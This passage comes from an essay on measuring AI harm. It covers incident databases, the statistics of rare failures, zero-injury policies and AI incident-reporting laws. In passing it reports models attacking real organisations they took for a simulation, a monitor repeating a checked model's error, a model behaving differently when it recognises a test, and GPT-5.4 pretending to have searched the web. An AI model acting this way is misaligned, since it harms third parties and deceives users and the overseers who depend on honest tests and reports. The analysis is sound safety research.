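The number of reported incidents has grown. According to Booth, reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's reports had passed the 2024 total. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the three months to January, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton.

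The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

If people use chatbots three times as much as before, each conversation is half as likely to do harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harmful cases, reports will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) while total harm rises by only half. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that journalists will lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, so reports could also fall while harm grows.

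The editors' choices also affect the count. Reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search made the database more complete, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The database also adds some incidents years after they happen. In the summer of 2026, for example, it added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions. A government that measured its progress against last year's figure might find a few years later that the figure had risen.

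The OECD tries to correct for media interest by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the total number of AI events in the news. In a January 2026 talk, it reported that this rate was stable even though incidents were rising, and it now says on its website that the share has fallen. This is a good reason not to be alarmed by the raw count. But news coverage is a poor measure of exposure to AI, because a product launch can produce hundreds of articles before anyone has used the product, and millions of ordinary conversations produce none.

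Companies' own figures have a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the number of accounts a company bans, or of child abuse images it reports, depends partly on how much it spends looking for them. A company that doubles its safety team may therefore seem to have a growing problem.

Driverless cars make it possible to check a news-based count against an official one. Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car entries in the news-based AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for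 delays of up to six months didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

Many of the official collisions were probably too minor for newspapers to cover, so the database may track serious crashes better than this result suggests. But driverless cars get a lot of press attention, and it is hard to see why the database would do better with biased hiring or emotional dependence, which journalists can't photograph.

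Incident databases are more useful for finding out how harm happens than for counting it. Hoffmann used more than 200 entries to identify six routes to harm. One is "integration harm", in which an AI system does damage because of the setting it is used in, even if it doesn't malfunction. Under Sweden's third rule, one well-documented wrongful arrest would be reason enough for a police force to start checking face matches against other evidence, even if nobody knows how many there have been.

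## What does a record of no harm prove when the harm is rare?

Some AI harms have no recorded cases to study. A company might test a new chatbot in 300,000 conversations, grade every answer accurately and find no failures. By the rule of three, which also applies to driverless cars, the chatbot could still fail once in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations a week would produce 10,000 failures.

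A billion queries a week is realistic, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

### One failure in a trillion

To reach zero, such a chatbot would need at least one whole year without a failure. If every conversation has the same small chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is about e^(−np). A billion conversations a week is 52 billion a year, so a 95% chance of a clean year requires

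e^(−52,000,000,000 · p) = 0.95

p ≈ 0.051 / 52,000,000,000 ≈ 1 / 1,000,000,000,000

or one failure in a trillion conversations. Showing by testing alone that a chatbot is this reliable would take an enormous number of conversations:

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at a billion conversations a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 a week |
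| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 a week |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 a week |
| 3 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 every 19 years |

Three trillion conversations is about 58 years of the chatbot's entire traffic.

The requirement is less strict if most failures hurt nobody. If only one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, the chatbot can give a dangerous answer once in a billion conversations and still have a 95% chance of a year without injuries. Three weeks of traffic without a dangerous answer would be enough to show that it meets that rate. Barriers between a bad answer and an injury therefore make a zero target easier to check as well as easier to reach. But this check requires knowing how often a dangerous answer leads to injury, and nobody knows that for chatbots and suicide.

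### When failures come together

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same and that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Real use breaks both assumptions. Somebody may find a wording that gets past the safeguards and post it online, and thousands of people may try it the same evening.

A fault might also appear only under certain conditions, such as on one date in the year. If one conversation in 1,000 failed on that day, there would be about 143,000 failures, but a test of any size on any other day would find none.

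For a given average failure rate, a clean year is also more likely when failures come in batches. If the chatbot's failures always came 1,000 at a time, it could average one failure per billion conversations, 1,000 times the rate in the calculation above, and still have a 95% chance of a clean year. In each of the other years it would fail at least 1,000 times. A clean year is therefore weakest as evidence about the failures that would do the most damage at once.

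### Good everyday safety and rare disasters

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that chance plays a large part in them, so a well-run organisation can have a disaster while a badly run one goes years without one. Once accidents are rare, a change in the yearly count may reflect luck more than any change in safety.

A nuclear plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a meltdown each year has an 82% chance of running for 20 years without one, and a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance is almost certain to run that long without one. If an inspector starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either kind, 20 years without a meltdown should lower the probability that it is the more dangerous kind only from 50% to 45%.

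Everyday accidents are common enough for an inspector to count, but a low count doesn't show that a nuclear plant is far from a meltdown. Broken legs depend on ladders and wet floors, while a meltdown depends on cooling, backup power and whether the operators understand what the reactor is doing. In April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work, when the well blew out and killed 11 people.

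A chatbot's record on rude or biased answers is likewise weak evidence of whether it would help someone make a virus. Small failures are more informative when they have the same cause as a possible large one. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, models mistook real organisations for part of a simulation and attacked them. The same mistake could do much more damage at a power company, so these incidents are probably better evidence about catastrophic risk than millions of uneventful chats.

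### What aircraft software taught engineers

Aircraft makers faced the problem of proving extreme reliability when they began relying on software to control flight. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

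Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. If a system had a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

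Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait nearly enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for an aircraft, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

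Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no other information should conclude from a clean record. After a period *t₀* without failure, the chance of a further period *t* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is a 50% chance that the system will last as long again. By this formula, a chatbot with one clean week behind it has only a 1 in 53 chance of getting through the next 52 weeks. It would need 19 clean years to have a 95% chance of one more.

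Engineers usually have other information, such as how carefully a team designed the system, but then most of their confidence comes from that information and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The engineer can reach that conclusion only if they already believed roughly the same thing before the test.

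### Can two safeguards make up for a short test?

A company could try to reach a failure rate of one in a trillion by combining two less reliable systems. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and a separate monitor misses one dangerous answer in a million, a dangerous answer gets through once in a trillion conversations. Testers could measure each rate separately with a few million examples.

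The calculation works only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons, and Butler and Finelli show why testing can't establish this. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably still show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed the failures were unrelated would then think the system about 1,000 times safer than it is.

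Experience gives little reason to assume that failures are unrelated. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. After reading the reasoning of the model it was checking, Anthropic's monitor made the same mistake as that model.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can run thousands of test conversations at the same time. If each conversation cost a tenth of a cent, three trillion would cost $3 billion, which the largest developers could perhaps afford. But another program would have to check the answers. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, it would raise about 300 million false alarms, and it would also miss some real failures.

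Looking back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing allows much longer tests, so the main doubt becomes whether the tests are set up and marked correctly. They still thought their basic message was valid after 20 years, but they deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

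### A record that keeps starting again

A chatbot model rarely stays in use for a year, whereas an aircraft's software may stay in service for decades. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, covers four ChatGPT models in use between August 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one every two months. At a billion conversations a week, a model would handle about nine billion in two months. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate could still be one in three billion, or about 17 failures a year at that volume.

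The record of earlier models is some evidence that a new one is safe, if the new one resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If a developer's last *n* products all met a safety requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten safe models, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Even this may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new model is the same kind of product as the old ones, and developers release new models largely because the new models can do things the old ones couldn't.

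Tests may also differ from real use in ways that a model can recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions were one clue. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so its clean record may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

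Some harms might happen only once. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed most people, or escaped human control for good, nobody could use the experience to prevent the next case. The record stays clean until such an event happens, whether the yearly risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million. The Swedish parliament's version of the third rule requires designers to act when there is only a risk of injury. That matters for these harms because a rule that required action only after someone was hurt would be useless against them.

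### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests, using the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when many people ask.

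Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of h · (p / q)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *p* is the probability that the real model would produce that answer, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version would. If a tenth of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the real model's risk is 1 in 10,000. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of about that size.

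The same study shows how easily a test can miss a dangerous wording. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 19%. The study's method is also limited in practice because it requires access to a model's internal workings and depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

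In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst request will be as people send more requests. They estimate the probability *p* that each test request would produce the harmful behaviour, then examine the ten highest probabilities. In many cases, these follow a pattern in which every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* by about the same fraction.

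Suppose that one request in 10 has at least a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time requests become ten times rarer, the worst request in 1,000 will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst in 10,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could estimate these risks without having found either request.

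Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for failures that had not yet appeared, but a factor of ten is large when deciding whether to release a model. They tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original sample, and both sets of requests came from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests. That would mean forecasting from 1,000 test requests to 52 billion in a year, about 50 million times as many, while attackers kept changing what they asked.

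OpenAI's method better handles the difference between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last answer with one written by the new model. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, in 20 categories such as sexual content and deceiving users about its use of tools. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The team made these predictions after the models' release, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates.

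The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they think engineers can reduce. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

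These forecasts are good enough to help with failures that happen a few times in 100,000 conversations, but a one-in-a-trillion failure is millions of times rarer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million. At a billion conversations a week, such a failure would happen about 100 times a week.

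### Setting a limit above zero

Since nobody can prove that a risk is zero, regulators in other industries often decide how much risk to allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear regulators, who consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

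A clean record can't confirm the lower figure either. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three million years of plant operation without an accident, or almost 7,000 years for the world's roughly 440 reactors. Nuclear engineers instead divide an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and a backup generator not starting. Many of these steps happen often enough to measure, and the engineers combine the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of the whole accident.

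Koessler and colleagues propose similar limits for the most capable AI systems. A limit might specify how much a model may increase the probability of a cyberattack that does a stated amount of damage. Such limits would make companies decide what risk is acceptable before they know how risky their new model is, when they have less reason to convince themselves of a convenient answer. They would also let regulators compare the risk of cyberattacks with that of biological weapons and spend more effort on whichever is greater.

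The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand model failures less well than engineers understand pump failures. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

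Dividing the risk into steps helps less when the probability of each step is a guess. If an estimate multiplies three probabilities, and each could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 1,000 in either direction. With a best estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, so nobody could tell whether the model met a limit of 1 in 10,000. A company that wanted to release the model could choose lower guesses, so regulators would need outside assessors to make separate estimates.

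Regulators would also have to choose the limit, and other industries have no standard one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. Testers can check a capability much more easily than a probability. Companies and lawmakers have since adopted thresholds of various kinds, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers still mostly use capabilities as a substitute for estimates of likelihood and severity.

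It also finds that developers measure added risk against different baselines. This could let the total risk grow without anyone breaking a rule. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before it, a company that releases six in a year can raise the risk by 77% while keeping every model within the limit. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, at least on paper.

Littlewood and Strigini complained that the aircraft industry demanded an extremely low failure rate for software and then, because nobody could prove that a system had achieved it, certified systems by an inadequate method. An AI regulator could easily do the same by announcing a limit of one in a million and accepting a few weeks of clean tests as proof. It would be more honest to set a looser limit that companies can show they meet, or to admit that a release involves a risk nobody can measure and let the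 public argue about whether to take it.

For failures that happen a few times in 100,000 conversations, regulators could set numerical limits now. They could require companies to publish a forecast of the failure rate before each release and the actual rate afterwards, which Williams and colleagues think would make risk assessments more transparent to outsiders. For catastrophes, they could follow American nuclear regulators, who use safety goals to help decide when plants need more protection. Such a limit can justify an expensive safeguard even when a company has never had an accident.

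## Would a zero target lead companies to report less harm?

Regulators can hold AI companies to a published failure rate only if the companies record their failures. A zero target could lead companies to record fewer of them, because the same companies would have to meet the target and keep the records. Vision Zero mostly avoids this problem for deaths because the police and doctors, not the road authority, record them.

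### How a target changes the count

Suppose a company runs a tutoring chatbot that gives students 200 dangerous answers a month. Reviewers check one conversation in five, so they find about 40 of these answers, and they class half of the 40 as serious. The company's record is

recorded harm = actual harm × share found × share classed as serious

200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20

The director now tells staff to halve that number. They could retrain the model, which might take months and a lot of money. They could also check only one conversation in ten, which would save money, or define "serious" more narrowly, which would cost nothing. Any of these would reduce the recorded number to about 10, but only retraining would protect students.

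A zero target can lead companies to report less harm even if nobody lies. Construction Dive quotes a safety director at a Californian oil and gas contractor, who says that a worker who closes a hand in a door and needs stitches has a recordable injury, while one who gets a bruise from the same accident doesn't. Somebody has to judge the cases in between, and a target gives them a reason to classify those injuries as not recordable.

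A zero target encourages underreporting more than most targets do. One more report makes little difference to a building site that has had 12 injuries and has a limit of 20, but if a bonus depends on having none, the first report loses all of it. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $500 for a quarter without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a cut hand costs the other 19 a total of $9,500, so they have a good reason to suggest putting a plaster on it instead of reporting it.

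An organisation that discourages bad news also stops hearing warnings. An explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. In *The Zero Safety Paradox*, Kunz quotes the platform's manager, who had thought all was well because "I never got a report that anything was wrong".

### Zero policies on British building sites

The best-known test of zero policies comes from British construction. Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, took 20 of the largest contractors by turnover and used their websites to decide which had adopted some form of zero target. They then compared the two groups' accident records from 2011–12 to 2014–15. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, gives the results:

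| | Zero policy (9 companies) | No zero policy (11 companies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major or specified injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and such injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

"Major or specified" injuries are those the law lists as serious, such as amputations and most fractures. Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a worker was "marginally more likely" to have a serious accident on a site with a zero policy.

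The difference could easily be due to chance. If the rounded rates are exact, the true rate at the zero companies could be anywhere from about 6% lower to 45% higher than at the others. The zero companies had about 58% of the turnover, so if deaths were spread at random in proportion to turnover, all four would occur at zero companies about 11% of the time. Turnover is a rough measure of exposure, because an expensive office tower may need fewer hours of dangerous work per pound of turnover than a road.

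Neucom objects to how the study grouped the companies. It believes that three of the four deaths in the zero group happened at Laing O'Rourke, a contractor whose board had signed up to a policy called "Mission Zero". But the contractor's safety director rejected the policy, and courts and a coroner later found basic failures of safety management. Neucom therefore moves these three deaths to the other group, leaving one death among the zero companies and three among the rest.

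Neucom is right that a website can't show what happens on a building site. But it examined this company because people had died there, and a company where people have died will usually turn out to have managed safety badly. If researchers remove such companies from the zero group afterwards, zero policies can't fail the test. A fair study would inspect the sites before looking at the accidents.

The study also provides little evidence about concealment. The zero companies recorded more serious injuries than the others, but both groups' figures came from employers and would not show whether one group hid more injuries than the other. Britain's safety regulator estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries that the law requires them to report.

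### Bonuses and blame

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and prominent critic of zero policies, argues that a call for zero gives workers nothing to act on because it doesn't tell them how to achieve it. If their employer also rewards a low count, the easiest way for them to help is to not report injuries. Managers then spend their time on trivial injuries while a serious danger grows. Kunz describes a manager who asked for a "safe walking" procedure after a worker tripped over his own feet in a dry car park, while hundreds of people at the same site were doing far more dangerous work.

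Injury counts seem to be a poor guide to deaths. A 2020 study by the Construction Safety Research Alliance, covering 17 years and 3.2 trillion hours of work, found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths, according to Construction Dive. This supports Dekker's view that a low count shouldn't reassure anyone, but not his stronger claim that a low count makes a disaster more likely. If that were true, companies with fewer recorded injuries should have had more deaths.

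There is little direct evidence on how bonuses affect injury reporting. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found only two studies on whether safety incentive schemes affect reporting, and neither found a link. Several experts still told the auditors that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting.

*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) compared American factory workers' own accounts with official records. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous year, yet about 30% had lost working time or gone onto restricted duties because of one. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal, and interviews with managers suggested that the managers' wish to reach a goal of no reported injuries was one barrier to reporting. This is close to the mechanism Dekker describes,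 though the evidence comes from one case study.

Workers also underreport harm where there is no zero target. *The incidence of construction site injuries to women in Delhi* cites studies in which building workers feared the consequences of reporting or thought of injuries as "part of the job". *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* found that the clinic at a Korean semiconductor company was managing 445 people with severe muscle and joint pain, far fewer than a survey of the workforce identified. A zero target therefore probably adds to existing underreporting.

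A zero target may reduce reporting partly by making managers want to punish people, which gives workers a motive to hide accidents. *The corporate quest for zero accidents* (Twaalfhoven and Kortleven, 2016) examines the Dutch operations of the steelmaker Tata, which aimed for no accidents. Under the philosophy behind that goal, companies should look for root causes instead of culprits. But several managers insisted on punishing unsafe behaviour, and the ambition to eliminate accidents seemed to be part of the reason.

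### The defence of zero-accident companies

Supporters of zero policies agree that companies can misuse them. *Vision Zero in Workplaces*, Zwetsloot and Kines's chapter in the Vision Zero Handbook, lists holding people accountable for reaching zero as a pitfall, especially when money depends on the result. They want companies to treat zero as a long-term ambition rather than a target. In reply to critics such as Dekker, they say the criticism rests more often on anecdotes than on research and mostly describes bad implementation.

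Their main evidence is a study of 27 companies in seven European countries that had committed to zero accidents. Researchers surveyed managers and workers and held workshops. They found strong commitment at all the companies and regarded it as the main driver of long-term improvement. But all 27 had already adopted the policy, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. Staff who volunteer for a workshop on their employer's safety policy are also unlikely to be hiding injuries.

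Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why a policy that isn't a target has a number in its name. They place the burden of proof on its supporters and recommend caution until it is clear that such policies don't damage accident reporting. This seems right to me because successful concealment leaves few traces, so a lack of proven cases is weak evidence that reporting is unharmed.

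One company's figures do allow a rough test. Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, so if concealment explained a company's progress, its recorded injuries should fall faster than its deaths. Shell, which calls its policy "Goal Zero", made 12 life-saving rules compulsory in 2008, after more than 350 employees and contractors had died in work-related incidents since 2000. Zwetsloot and Kines report what happened by 2011:

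| | Shell | Other oil and gas companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of fatal incidents | −71% | −39% |
| Rate of injuries that cost working time | −40% | −21% |

Deaths at Shell fell more than injuries, whereas concealing injuries would have produced the opposite pattern. Shell acted because its death rate was high, so part of the fall in deaths may have been a return to normal. The rules were also strict, and anyone who broke one or tolerated a breach faced disciplinary action. But Shell punished dangerous acts, such as speeding, and an employee could report an injury without having broken a rule.

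### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

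The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports.

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of a mistake or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.
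2. NASA's analysts read it, and may call the sender to ask for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and send back a slip that proves the person reported.
4. NASA warns airlines and regulators about the hazard.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will usually waive the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days.

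The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

After a 2001 Danish law let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, their reports rose from 15 in a year to 980. The number rose because controllers had started to share what they knew, not because flying had become far more dangerous, but an official with a target of zero reports would have seen the rise as a catastrophe.

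Aviation's confidential reporting system encourages openness, but it can't measure how often a problem occurs, and NASA warns that this is a limit of its voluntary reports. Airlines must report accidents separately to investigators. A zero target makes sense for those accidents but would ruin the confidential system.

AI companies could fairly easily use the same method to protect individual employees. Protecting whole companies is riskier, because a company might try to escape the penalty for ignoring a danger by reporting it. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, since they could die in a crash, while a faulty chatbot usually doesn't endanger the engineers at the company that made it.

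### AI reporting duties in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compulsory reports backed by fines:

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | Highest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Each country decides |
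| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

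Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the obligations for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The amendment delayed those for AI in products such as medical devices by 12 months, to August 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

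National law sets the penalty for failing to send an Article 73 report, but the Act itself sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for companies that lack proper reporting procedures. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious incident reports. The separate duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

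California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
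- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Adam Raine's suicide would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably would too, since they injured nobody and the company found no concealment. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A fall in that figure could be misleading, because a company can lower it by getting worse at recognising users in danger.

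All these duties depend on what a company notices, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when it determines that one has happened. If a company finds an incident and thinks there is a one in ten chance that California would learn of it anyway, the expected fine for not reporting it is at most $100,000. The fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so even the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

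A report could help people who are suing the company. California exempts the reports from public records requests and protects employees who disclose catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't offer companies a waiver like the FAA's. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, says that neither the EU's law nor California's settles whether a report should trigger automatic consequences or only add to the evidence. It recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, much as aviation does.

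### Can outside evaluators check the records?

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for harm that it would prefer not to find. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

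These arrangements make concealment harder, but a handful of evaluators can't check the company's count of harm by reading conversations themselves. Six evaluators each reading 100 conversations a day for 250 days would get through 150,000 in a year. If a failure happened once in a million conversations, they would have an 86% chance of missing it, even though a company handling a billion conversations a week would have 1,000 such failures each week. They would do better to test the company's own detection, for instance by planting known dangerous conversations and seeing how many its reviewers find.

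The scope of an evaluator's agreement with a company matters more than redactions. An evaluator whose agreement covers only catastrophic risks may never see the records on suicidal users, whereas it would know about a redaction. The company could also let evaluators publish the number of redactions and the reason for each. Delays can do more damage than redactions, since a warning about a model may be of little use once a newer model has replaced it.

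Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, but AI companies invited their evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Even examiners with legal powers can fail to act on warnings. Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its staff aggressive sales targets, and between 2009 and 2016 they opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank's federal regulator later admitted that its examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the targets but did not follow them up properly.

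Outsiders can also estimate what is missing by comparing two separate lists, a method called capture-recapture, which *The incidence of construction site injuries to women in Delhi* used for building sites. If the lists are independent, then

total incidents ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

Suppose an AI company records 40 serious incidents, and an outside body collects 30 from hospitals, complaints and lawsuits. If 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. The lists contain 60 different incidents between them, so about 60 more are on neither. The true number may be higher, because the worst cases are likely to reach both lists. If the company's own count fell to 10 the next year while the estimated total stayed near 120, the company would be recording a smaller share of incidents without having made its product safer.

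## What could a zero-harm target for AI look like?

A falling count of incidents can mislead, and even an accurate count records harm only after it has happened. *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022* (Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) warns that chance can move Sweden's annual number of road deaths by as much as 15%. The fall from 213 deaths in 2024 to 203 in 2025 may therefore be due to chance. Sweden's Trafikverket also tracks leading indicators, which are measured conditions known or believed to drive later harm.

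### Indicators on Swedish roads

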